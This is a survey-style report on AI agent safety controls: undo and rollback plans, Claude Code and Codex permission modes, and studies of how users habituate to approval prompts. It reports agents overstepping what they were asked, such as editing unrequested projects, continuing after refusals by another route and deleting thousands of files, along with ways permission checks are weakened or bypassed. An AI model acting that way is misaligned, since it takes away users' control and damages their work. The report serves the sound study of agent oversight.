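In CoAgent, Lyu and colleagues require a tool to contain its own undo before any agent can use it. Each tool that changes something has three parts, called prepare, exec and reverse. For a command that drops (deletes) a database called `foo`, they work as follows:

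1. Prepare saves the database's structure and all its rows to a temporary folder.
2. Exec drops the database.
3. Reverse is a script that rebuilds the database from the saved copy. The framework can run it at any time until the agent's session commits.

The tool must save the copy before the drop, because the drop destroys the information that the reverse script needs. The copy may still miss rows that other programs write between the start of the save and the drop, unless the tool blocks those writes. CoAgent also empties the temporary folder when the session commits, so a user who notices the loss later will find no copy there. This suits CoAgent's purpose of letting several agents work on the same system without spoiling each other's work, but a tool that protects users from an agent's mistakes would have to keep the copy for longer.

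In one experiment, a tool-building agent wrote 12 tools for changing a cluster, each with an undo operation that ran. But nobody can write an undo operation for sending an email or making a payment. CoAgent labels such tools unrecoverable. It puts the agents in a fixed order and refuses an agent's unrecoverable call until all earlier agents have committed their work. This prevents an agent from sending an email based on information that another agent is about to change. It doesn't check whether the user wanted the email sent, so these tools still need an approval gate.

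### Restoring the old state can erase later work

A rollback can also do damage if somebody has changed the data since the agent did. Waghmare and Sufi tested this by letting an agent's tool edit a text file, sometimes making a second edit to represent a colleague's work, and then trying to undo only the agent's edit. They compared three methods on four versions of the file: restoring the whole snapshot, restoring it only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit, and using a three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current version to separate the two sets of changes.

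| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore whole snapshot | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| Colleague edited another paragraph | Colleague's work erased | No restore; colleague's work kept | Agent's edit removed; colleague's work kept |
| Colleague edited the same line | Colleague's work erased | No restore; colleague's work kept | No restore; colleague's work kept |

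All four versions gave the same results. A merge is the most useful of the three when the edits are separate, but when they overlap, a person has to decide what to keep.

Undoing a Git commit could also fail. The usual command removes the latest commit from the branch, whoever made it. If a colleague had added a commit after the agent's, the command removed the colleague's commit and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file stayed on disk. In another case, the agent committed in the middle of a merge, and undoing the commit restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was in progress. The registry had classed the commit tool as restorable with no exceptions for these situations.

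An agent's tool created a table in a SQLite database, and someone else then added a row to it. Removing the table restored the database to its exact starting state but also deleted that row. A test that only compared the database before the table was created and after it was removed would have passed this as a perfect rollback.

A conditional update did better. After the agent changed a value in a row, the researchers set it back only if the row still held the agent's value. This restored the old value without affecting later edits to other rows. If someone had since changed the same row, the update did nothing. The researchers had to save the old value beforehand because the database tool makes its changes permanent immediately.

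Recovery can depend on the user's browser. Waghmare and Sufi closed tabs that contained unsaved drafts and then reopened them. Text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a rich editor, which has formatting buttons, did not come back in any of the three. When the page saved the text after every change, the whole draft came back in all three. The researchers operated Safari differently from the other two, so the browser may not be the only cause of the different results.

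All of these cases were chosen to test particular claims about recovery, so the results show that the failures exist but not how common they are. The later edits also came one at a time, so the experiments didn't cover busy systems, where a colleague might save a change between the check and the restore.

None of these methods can reverse a disclosure. If an agent leaks a password, its owner can replace it to stop further use, but that doesn't recover anything an intruder has already copied. Rolling back can also lead an agent to repeat an external action. Replit's rollback, for example, also reverted the agent's conversation. An agent restored this way may have no record that it already sent a payment, and could send it again. Waghmare and Sufi point to ACRFence, a system that records irreversible effects to limit what an agent retries after a restore.

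### What a rollback plan must contain

An approver who hears that an action "can be undone" needs to know how. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that having an undo command isn't enough to justify letting an agent act alone. The table lists what a plan should state before anyone approves the action, using an invented example in which an agent proposes to delete inactive customer accounts.

| Part of the plan | What it should state | Example |
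|---|---|---|
| Saved state | What the copy includes, when it was made and where it is | Accounts and linked orders, copied just before the deletion to storage the agent can't reach |
| Restoring party | Who can restore it without anyone else's permission | The database administrator on duty |
| Time limit | How long the copy lasts and how long a restore takes | Copy kept for 30 days; restore takes two hours |
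| Test of the restore | When someone last tried it and what they checked | Yesterday, on a test server, with a comparison of every row |
| Residue | What will still be different afterwards | Customers will have received closure emails; staff must merge any newer orders by hand |

The test should include changes made after the snapshot, since Waghmare and Sufi's SQLite rollback went wrong only when another user had added a row. The time limit should cover both the hours it takes to notice the problem and the restore.

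*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents TaskVM, a system for agents that operate ordinary apps by clicking and typing. TaskVM previews which steps a rollback would reverse and flags effects that it can't compensate for automatically. It restored the earlier state in four of six trials. Two comparison agents, which had no restore function, did so in none of their eight trials.

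If any part of the plan is missing, the gate should treat the action as irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier already does this for the saved state. It counts an edit as restorable only after the harness confirms it has made the copy. In the trials where the copy failed, the harness withheld the edit.

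## How coding agents ask for permission

A rollback plan helps an approver only if the system pauses the call while they read it. Coding agents have well-documented permission gates that do this, because they run shell commands on machines that also hold the user's own work. Their rules and modes mostly classify calls by the command's wording, the folder or network it reaches, and the user's settings. Whether the effect can be undone usually matters only indirectly.

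### One command through Claude Code

Suppose Claude Code proposes `npm test && git clean -fd`. The first command runs the project's tests. The second deletes files and folders that Git isn't tracking, so Git can't restore them. The user has written one rule, which allows `npm test`.

Anthropic documents the order in which the harness checks such a line:

1. The harness splits the line at `&&` and looks at both commands.
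2. If either command matches a deny rule, the harness refuses the line.
3. If either matches an ask rule, it prompts the user, even if a narrower allow rule also matches.
4. The line runs if every command in it matches an allow rule or belongs to a built-in set of read-only commands, such as `ls`. Here the tests qualify and the deletion doesn't.
5. If no rule has settled the matter, the permission mode does.

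In Manual mode, the last step produces a prompt that shows the command and a short description. The user can approve the command, approve it and stop future prompts for similar commands, approve it and switch the session to auto mode, or refuse. Refusing without a comment ends the agent's turn. If the user adds a comment, the model receives it as the reason for the refusal and the agent continues.

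Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists what each of the six modes allows, and a newer Anthropic description covers what the automated reviewer in auto mode blocks by default.

| Mode | What runs without a prompt | `git clean -fd`, if no rule matches |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reads | The user gets a prompt |
| Accept edits | Reads, file edits and common file commands in the working folder | The user gets a prompt |
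| Plan | Reads, and commands the reviewer approves | The reviewer decides, or the user if there is no reviewer |
| Auto | Reads, edits in the working folder, and whatever the reviewer approves | The reviewer blocks it by default |
| Don't ask | Reads and pre-approved tools | The harness refuses it |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything | It runs |

In accept-edits mode, an agent can run common file commands, including `rm`, without a prompt. It can therefore delete an untracked file with `rm` without asking, even though another command that causes the same loss requires a prompt.

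In Claude Code, deny rules apply in every mode. Ask rules still prompt the user in auto and bypass modes, but in don't-ask mode they become refusals. A user who wants to review every `git clean` can therefore add one ask rule that applies in every mode. But the rule matches the command's text, and Anthropic warns that it covers the form the model usually produces and isn't a security boundary around the program. Claude Code also has an optional sandbox, which doesn't depend on the command's wording. Its auto-allow setting runs sandboxed commands without prompting, though they can still delete the working folder.

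In Claude Code, no allow rule can approve an `rm` command that it recognises as aimed at the home folder, the working folder or the root of the disk. In auto and bypass modes, it shows a prompt in the terminal with a two-minute countdown and refuses the command if nobody answers. Users can turn that prompt off in bypass mode.

For most people, Claude Code sessions no longer start in Manual mode. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes the earlier default, under which Claude Code asked before making changes or running most commands. Anthropic then introduced auto mode as an opt-in feature in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, and in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced it as the starting mode on Pro, Max and Team subscriptions from 14 August. Since version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code start in auto mode on every plan, unless the user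 or an administrator has chosen otherwise. Scripted runs, where nobody is present to answer, now start in Manual mode and refuse any call that hasn't been approved in advance. A project's own settings files can't start a session in auto or bypass mode, so a downloaded repository can't switch the prompts off that way.

### One command through Codex

Codex starts from the sandbox. In its usual set-up, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the agent can read files, edit the workspace and run routine commands there, and it asks only when it needs to go further. Suppose that it proposes `npm install`, which downloads packages. *Codex Source Dive (V)*, a blog post about the program's code, describes several gates that a command has to cross:

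1. Codex compares the command's opening words with its rules. A rule can allow the command outside the sandbox, require a prompt or forbid it.
2. If no rule applies, the sandbox limits what the command can reach. Network access is off by default, so the download can't go ahead, and the agent has to request approval.
3. The approval policy determines whether anyone receives that request. Under `on-request`, it goes to the user, or to an automated reviewer if the user has chosen one. Under `never`, nobody is asked, and the agent does what it can inside the sandbox.

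Users set the sandbox and the approval policy separately. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes the common combinations.

| Sandbox | Approval policy | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `read-only` | `on-request` | Asks before edits, commands or network access |
| `workspace-write` | `untrusted` | Edits files freely, but asks before commands outside a trusted set |
| `workspace-write` | `on-request` | Asks before edits outside the workspace or network access |
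| `danger-full-access` | `never` | No sandbox and no prompts |

A newer system, which OpenAI's *Permissions* describes, puts the file and network limits into named profiles, but the older settings still work.

This design asks about far fewer commands than Claude Code's Manual mode, but it bases prompts on whether a command crosses the sandbox boundary. A script that deletes a folder of untracked notes inside the workspace stays within that boundary, so under `on-request` it can run without approval. Codex partly guards against such losses by checking whether a version control system such as Git tracks the workspace, and it recommends `read-only` if not. It also makes the `.git` folder read-only inside the sandbox, which protects the saved history from the agent. Codex always asks before calling an MCP tool labelled destructive, even if the tool is also labelled read-only.

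### Other tools draw the line elsewhere

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) compared 21 production agent systems as of April 2026. Google's Gemini CLI started in a restricted mode that asked about every action. The code editor Cursor let the agent edit files but asked before shell commands. GitHub Copilot's agent mode in VS Code stopped at a sandbox boundary, as Codex does.

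Inventive HQ reports that Gemini CLI's sandbox is off by default but turns on automatically in "YOLO" mode, which approves everything. This arrangement is unusual but sensible, because the sandbox is on when no person is checking the calls. Claude Code's bypass mode leaves sandboxing to the user, with a warning to use the mode only in a container or virtual machine.

### Approving once, for a session or always

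A user who approves a single command has seen exactly what will run. An approval for the session also covers commands the model hasn't written yet. A permanent approval extends to later tasks, when the user may have forgotten giving it.

How long an approval lasts can depend on the kind of action. In Claude Code, an approval for file edits ends with the session, whereas "don't ask again" for a shell command saves a rule that applies to every future session in that repository. If the user chose "don't ask again" in the example above, the harness would save a rule only for the deletion, because the tests already had one. According to OpenAI (2026), the Codex prompt lets the user approve an action once or approve that type of action for the session.

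The wording of a saved rule determines how much it permits. OpenAI's sample rules for Codex let the agent view and list pull requests but don't cover merging them. A Claude Code rule such as `Bash(python:*)` is much broader, even though it names only one program, because Python code can delete files, contact a server or start any other program. Anthropic calls such rules "essentially equivalent in practice" to allowing every shell command. Deny rules don't solve this problem, because a rule against `rm` doesn't block a deletion made inside a Python script.

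In auto mode, Claude Code suspends these broad rules so that the commands still reach the reviewer, and restores them when the user leaves the mode.

### How users set these systems

Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a shell allow-rule by hand. It also reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python. Anthropic does not say whether the last two figures are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all active users, 48% had in effect removed the permission check for shell commands. If they are shares of those with a rule, about 24% of active users had.

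Users started 25% of interactive sessions in bypass mode, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The 62% is hard to interpret because it counts someone who once stopped prompts for `npm test` together with someone who never sees a prompt. The 25% is a share of sessions, so a smaller group of heavy users could account for much of it. Some of the bypass sessions may also have run in containers, where Anthropic considers the mode acceptable.

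The share with hand-made rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Part of that growth could have happened without users becoming more willing to write rules, because a saved rule stays until someone deletes it. The figures predate the August change of default, and Anthropic published them to justify that change.

OpenAI reports a similar pressure among its own staff but gives no figures for how they set their approvals. Internally, it uses an automated reviewer to reduce how often people have to approve actions. It also enforces a configuration that permits only the `read-only` and `workspace-write` sandboxes, so employees can't choose full access. This guarantees a boundary around the agent, but doesn't ensure that anyone reads the prompts to approve actions beyond it.

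### What else an approval could look like

Of the 21 systems that Wang and colleagues examined, 15 ask for approval while the agent is running. The survey also covers 59 papers and 26 security plugins, and shows that developers have many choices in how they design permission systems.

| Choice | Common in products | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| What the user approves | One command or tool call | A batch of calls, a plan, a set of file changes, wider access, a type of action for the session |
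| How the harness reduces interruptions | It remembers "always allow" | A sandbox, risk screening, one approval for a whole plan, no approvals at all |
| What the prompt shows | The raw command, or only a request to proceed | An explanation of the risk, a comparison of old and new text, a plan, a summary with expandable detail |
| How the user can answer | Allow or deny, often with an option to remember | Edit the call first, or send it back with comments |

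It is easy to build an agent that remembers approvals, but each saved approval expands what the agent may do without asking again. Wang and colleagues found that in most products, permissions can grow but not shrink during a session. Claude Code users can see and delete every saved rule, but only if they open a settings dialog.

A sandbox reduces prompts without adding to that list. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that sandboxing cut prompts in Claude Code by 84%. They are most enthusiastic about risk screening, which interrupts the user only for calls it rates as dangerous. One research system, RTBAS, stopped every targeted attack in its tests and lost 2% of its usefulness. But those tests dealt with attacks, and a screen tuned to detect hijacked calls may not flag an overreaching agent that deletes the wrong folder while trying to help.

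Approving a plan replaces many small decisions with one larger one. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests, which is some evidence that they engage more with plans. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, though, because rejecting a plan is often a way to ask for a better one before any work is lost. A plan also can't show the exact commands that will follow. In Claude Code, the first option for accepting a plan normally also switches the session to auto mode, or to bypass mode if the user started the session with bypass enabled. One click then approves the plan and lets the agent carry it out without prompts.

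Wang and colleagues also argue that human participation is indispensable, partly because no production system in their sample relied on a model to check actions against the user's intent. That reason is already weaker, because the reviewer that is now Claude Code's default blocks actions that go beyond the user's request, according to Anthropic. They also argue that a prompt often leaves out things only the user knows, such as whether a folder of temporary files contains anything worth keeping, and this argument holds up better.

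### What practitioners do at the prompt

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. These answers are self-reported and come from volunteers recruited partly through online forums about AI agents, so the real level of attention is probably lower.

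Most respondents (76.6%) examine requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely than other requests, and 69.2% are less willing to allow deletion than other actions. Almost all are more comfortable with read-only access. Some interviewees considered whether they could undo an action, and one relied on backups and Git to recover from mistakes. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts state whether an action can be rolled back and how.

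Several interviewees had problems that a yes-or-no prompt would not have solved. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace so it could change one project, and it also edited other projects, which it had permission to do but hadn't been asked to do. Another refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether that approach respected the refusals. A person who denies a command may object to that command or to the idea behind it, and the agent can't tell which from a plain "no". Claude Code's comment field lets the user explain, but only a deny rule would make the harness enforce the refusal.

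The interviews also cast doubt on systems that learn from past approvals. Wang and colleagues cite one that predicts users' decisions with 85.1% accuracy. A third of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they had become less careful over time, and interviewees described approving requests because they were tired or had a deadline. A system trained on those approvals could predict them accurately and still allow actions the user would have refused after reading the request.

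### Do prompts keep the user in control?

The main defence of prompts is that they let the user stop a call before it takes effect. This is true for some users, such as the 22.4% in Salerno and colleagues' survey who refuse to give blanket permission and want to be asked each time.

Permission prompts give users control only while they are switched on, and the users who see the most prompts have the most reason to switch them off. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees, who sometimes goes straight to bypass mode, said that prompts defeat the point of being faster "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Anthropic reports that the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. Neither account proves that frequent prompts cause most bypassing. Anthropic's figures don't compare users who get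 many prompts with users who get few, and some people may bypass the checks because they trust the model or work in a container. Still, users give this explanation, and it fits the popularity of rules that turn off prompts for a whole programming language.

Bypass mode carries a high risk because it turns off almost all prompts at once. Someone who turns it on to avoid prompts for test runs also loses the prompts for deletions. In the rule for when a prompt is worthwhile, this sets *d*, the chance that the approver notices a problem, to zero for almost every call in the session.

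A permission gate that prompts less often can show users more of the dangerous commands if it also leads them to bypass it less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one gate prompts for every command, but users bypass it in 25% of sessions. Another prompts only for commands it classes as irreversible and misses 10% of them, but users bypass it in only 5% of sessions. If irreversible commands are equally common in all sessions, the first gate shows users 75% of them and the second shows 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%. The result depends on how much bypassing would fall, which can't be determined from the published figures.

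Users of current tools can already build something close to the second gate. In Claude Code, they can let routine commands run in the sandbox without prompts and write ask rules for the few commands they could not undo. Those rules prompt the user even in bypass mode. Administrators can disable bypass mode for everyone, but that alone would leave users with just as many prompts and a reason to write broad allow rules such as `Bash(python:*)`.

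## What people do when asked to confirm again and again

Even a prompt that bypass mode can't switch off protects users only if they read it. Long before coding agents appeared, psychologists and security researchers studied whether people keep reading such messages after seeing many of them, mostly with browser warnings, app permissions and licence agreements.

### How habituation differs from carelessness

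Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to a repeated signal. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues explain in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018) that the brain forms a model of a warning when a person first sees it and automatically compares later warnings with that model. If a later warning seems to match, the person gives it less attention.

A habituated user may mean to check every prompt and still fail to notice that one is different, whereas a careless user notices the warning and ignores it. Vance and colleagues add that habituation is unconscious, so people can't reliably report it. That casts some doubt on the answers of the 47.7% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents who said they read permission requests carefully. Tiredness is a separate problem, since a tired person responds less to everything, including new things.

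Habituation starts quickly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used brain scans and found that activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling after that. Vance and colleagues then scanned 15 people on five consecutive days while tracking their eyes. On average, a person's gaze rested on 9.1 points of an image on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Attention recovered somewhat overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline.

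The people in the scanner had nothing at stake, so Vance and colleagues also ran a three-week field experiment. Each weekday, 102 students installed and ranked three unfamiliar apps on their own Android phones, using an app store the researchers had built. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as charging purchases to their credit card or deleting their photos. The students had passed a quiz on these permissions and knew they could lose course credit for reviewing too many dangerous apps.

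At the start, the students rejected 87% of the risky apps. Three weeks later, those who always saw the same warning design rejected 55%. They saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, while Anthropic describes developers who face dozens or hundreds of permission decisions a day.

The students were still worried about the danger. In a survey at the end, they rated their concern about the risky permissions at 6.03 out of 7, compared with 1.97 for the safe ones. Some may have rushed to finish the day's task, but a second group with the same task and the same reasons to hurry still rejected 76% of the risky apps at the end. The second group's warnings changed in appearance every time, so at least part of the first group's decline came from seeing the same design repeatedly.

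### Habituation to one message can spread to another

People can overlook a warning they have never seen before because it resembles something they routinely dismiss. Böhme and Köpsell, in *Trained to accept?* (2010), found signs of this when they showed 12 versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more the dialog looked like a software licence agreement, the more blindly users accepted it. Polite wording and button labels that stressed a free choice made people less likely to consent. They attributed the blind acceptance to years of compulsory licence agreements, but didn't test that explanation.

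Vance, Eargle and colleagues, in *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), directly tested whether habituation to routine notifications carries over to security warnings. They paid 600 online workers to sort pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons. After each picture, a notification showed the worker's score, and the worker had to click to continue. Each worker also saw one security warning, after either the first picture or the fifteenth.

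One warning, a request for the user's location, looked much like the score notification. The reported odds ratios imply that about 25% of people accepted it after the first picture and about 46% after the fifteenth. For a similar-looking request to install a browser add-on, acceptance rose from about 25% to 39%, though the statistical evidence for that rise is weaker. Acceptance did not rise significantly for two file messages that looked different. One of these was hardly ever accepted after either the first or the fifteenth picture, so it is weaker evidence that a different look helps.

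To check for tiredness, the researchers showed some workers a picture of a yellow duck in place of the warning. Workers dismissed the duck no faster after 15 pictures than after one, so tiredness probably doesn't explain the results.

Coding agents usually use the same prompt design for test runs and deletions. If these findings apply here too, each routine approval makes users a little more likely to miss a deletion prompt.

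### Browser warnings that people obey

People don't ignore every warning. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) measured how often Firefox and Chrome users clicked through browser warnings, across more than 25 million real warnings. Malware and phishing warnings concern dangerous sites. An SSL warning means the browser couldn't verify a site's identity, which may indicate an attack but is often caused by a badly configured server.

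| Warning | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Akhawe and Felt conclude that design has a large effect, but the gap between the two SSL figures has other causes too. Firefox remembered a user's exception for a site by default, while Chrome repeated the warning at every visit. Chrome also gave users no way past the warning on some sensitive sites, such as PayPal, which removed some cases where people are most cautious. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points.

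The speed at which users clicked through Chrome's SSL errors fits habituation. About half of the users who saw the most common error clicked through within 1.7 seconds. For the two rarer errors, about half had clicked through after 2.2 and 2.7 seconds.

The malware and phishing warnings were almost always right, so people had good reason to believe them. Permission prompts in coding agents are more like the SSL warning, because they appear often and usually concern something harmless.

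### A dangerous command among routine prompts

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users rejected 3% of single requests and 39% of plans. These rates don't show whether users read the prompts, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were fine. Measuring attention requires planting a command that nobody should approve and counting how many people refuse it.

Anthropic published such an experiment in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

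Of 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. The classifier behind auto mode, Claude Code's automated reviewer, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands from the beginning, so habituation during the test doesn't explain most of the failure. They may have brought habits from other tools, failed to understand the command or felt safe in a test environment. The drop from 17% to 5% is also uncertain evidence of habituation, because Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the timing of the swap. If it didn't, the testers who had got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest all along.

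The testers probably caught fewer dangerous commands because they had no code of their own to lose. Akhawe and Felt describe a 2007 laboratory study in which 53% of all participants clicked through a warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. In another laboratory study, 46% of participants said they clicked through because they felt safe or wanted to finish the task. Developers working on their own projects would therefore probably catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands, but even three times that rate would be about 41%, less than half the classifier's rate.

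The test also favoured the classifier because each session contained one danger that was plain from the command itself, so a developer's private knowledge of a project was no help. The article does not report how often the testers or the classifier refused harmless commands in the experiment, which matters because an approver that refused everything would have scored 100%.

Anthropic also sells the product that won the comparison, and it doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious they were.

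Anthropic's data from real use is consistent with this. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a production-level harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. These users had real work at stake, but they had chosen their own modes, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

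### When people write the rules themselves

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, calendar and travel tasks. The tasks required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, posting publicly about the user's trip or reading private messages.

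One group approved or refused each action. In a second group, a model let eight actions through and asked the participant about the other ten, which included all seven cases of overreach. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approve each action | Model screens first | Own rules |
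|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who approved each action. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the model-screened group, but that difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

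The rules did little because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which sent most decisions back to a prompt. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule. Even for private information, where "never" would have blocked two overreaching actions and nothing useful, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". Participants had also answered questions about similar actions before the task. In 56 cases, someone who had answered "never" later got a prompt for a matching action, and they approved it in 24 of them.

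The rules group approved 66.8% of the overreach it saw in prompts, compared with 40.3% in the group that approved each action. Part of this gap may arise because people who set a rule to "never" got no prompts to refuse. But that can't explain all of it, because even counting automatic decisions, about 60% of all overreach went ahead in the rules group, compared with about 40% in the group that approved each action. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel they had already done the checking, but Yan didn't collect their reasons. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so that feeling was a poor guide to how well they were protected.

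Yan added 19 of the 35 people in the rules group later, without random assignment, although the result was similar when they were excluded. Nobody's real money or data was at risk. Some of the overreach was mild enough that approving it may not have been a mistake. For example, in the group that decided on every action, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm their flight. Excluding that call, the group blocked about 68% of overreach.

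### Why the two studies differ

In Yan's study, participants who were asked to approve each action refused 59.6% of overreach, more than four times the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused. The studies don't contradict each other, because Anthropic compared people with a model, while Yan compared different ways of involving people. In Yan's second group, the model flagged every case of overreach, and people still approved 46.1% of them. The set-ups differed in several ways, which might explain the difference in refusal rates.

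| | Anthropic's testers | Yan's participants who approved each action |
|---|---|---|
| Their task | A coding exercise interrupted by prompts | Deciding what an assistant may do |
| Prompts in a session | More than 50 for some | 18 |
| Actions to refuse | One | Seven |
| What the prompt showed | A command | A plain sentence, with any amount or recipient |
| Share refused | 13.6% | 59.6% |

The number of prompts can't explain most of the gap, because Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% even early in a session. Yan's participants had nothing to do except judge actions, and more than a third of the actions deserved a refusal. They also had a strong hint about what to look for, because minutes earlier Yan had asked them whether an assistant should buy unrequested extras, post publicly or read private messages on its own.

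Anyone can understand "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass", whereas a shell command takes technical knowledge and some effort to read. All of these differences helped Yan's participants, but neither study varied them one at a time, so the results don't show which mattered most. A developer at work is more like Anthropic's testers than Yan's participants, except that the developer owns the code.

### Fewer prompts

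The most obvious remedy is to ask less often. Vance and colleagues cite an experiment in which showing a dialog more often cut the share of people who immediately noticed a change in it to about a third. In their own field experiment, people were more likely to reject a risky app after at least a day without warnings, which suggests that gaps between prompts also help.

But Yan's second and third groups saw 10 or 11 prompts rather than 18, and neither blocked more overreach than the first. The difference may have been too small to matter, since even 18 prompts is not many. In Anthropic's experiment, fewer prompts might have kept testers blocking dangerous commands at close to their early rate of 17%, but most would still have gone through. Asking people less often may therefore be necessary but not sufficient.

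### Changing the prompt's appearance

Direct evidence from the field supports varying the design of warnings. After three weeks, students whose app warnings varied still rejected 76% of risky apps, compared with 55% for students whose warnings stayed the same. Vance and colleagues also cite an older laboratory study in which people ignored risky warnings less often when the buttons changed position at random. However, the rejection rate among students who saw varied warnings still fell by 11 percentage points with only about five warnings a day, so a varied design may lose its effect much faster for someone who sees a hundred a day.

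Irreversible actions should probably have a distinctive design that other prompts don't use. If every prompt changes its look, the harmless ones also draw attention. *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), a later journal article with the same main title as the Batman study, supports this approach. It describes two field experiments and one brain-imaging experiment in which a different appearance or way of responding reduced the carry-over from routine notifications to security warnings.

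### Delays and extra clicks

A forced delay would disable the approve button for a few seconds. The evidence for it is indirect. Akhawe and Felt found that 47% of people who clicked through Chrome's SSL warning did so within 1.5 seconds, while 47% of those who turned back did so within 3.5 seconds. A delay would prevent the quickest approvals. But people who turned back may have taken longer because they were reading, and making everyone else wait doesn't make them read, since they can look at another window until the button works. At 100 prompts a day, a three-second delay also adds five minutes of waiting, which gives users another reason to turn the prompts off.

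Requiring extra clicks seems to do little to stop people. Firefox required three clicks to get past its SSL warning, and 84% of people who made the first two also made the third. People got past Chrome's malware warning, which took two clicks, more often than Firefox's, which took one. Akhawe and Felt suggest that users decide once, when the warning appears, and then click as many times as they have to.

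### Typing the name of what will be deleted

Some services make users type the name of a database or project before they can delete it. This may work better than another click because the user has to look at the name and respond in an unfamiliar way. None of the studies described here tested this directly. The closest evidence comes from *The Fog of Warnings*, which found that a different way of responding reduces carry-over.

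Typing the name of the resource to be deleted should help most when the agent has chosen the wrong one. A PocketOS employee who expected a change to the staging environment would have had good reason to stop if asked to type the name of a production volume. Typing the name helps less when the agent has chosen the right resource but deleting it is a bad idea. It would also lose its effect if the harness required it for every temporary folder, since users would soon copy and paste the name without thinking.

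### Offering undo instead of a warning

These measurements reduce the value of a prompt in the earlier example, where an agent was about to overwrite a customer table, the expected loss was $200, and the approver noticed half of all problems. If the approver notices only 13.6%, as in Anthropic's experiment, a prompt saves $27.20 instead of $100. At the 5% measured late in a session, it saves $10. The prompt is still worthwhile because it costs only $2.98, but it leaves an expected loss of $172.80 or $190, while the snapshot costs 50 cents and leaves $2.

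Undo works better here because the user only has to notice the damage afterwards, not predict it from a command. Users noticed immediately in 83% of Zhong and colleagues' reports where the timing was known. For reversible actions, Yan proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel, followed by a chance to undo, but hasn't tested it. Disclosures and other actions that undo can't reverse still need a confirmation prompt, and the user is more likely to read it if they haven't already had to confirm fifty harmless commands.

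## What a confirmation request should show

Even a user who reads every confirmation request needs to be told what the action will do. Most requests show a command and leave the user to work out its effect, which can be impossible even when the command is short. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

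### A cleanup script that followed links

In September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The post has disappeared, but TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* and other outlets described it. Nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

InternetUA's *Я щось зламав* (2026) reports that a developer told an AI agent to copy the files it needed, repair and test the copies, and leave the original working environment unchanged. Ten of the 11 repair tasks went well. The last was to rebuild the "mirror", the copy used for testing.

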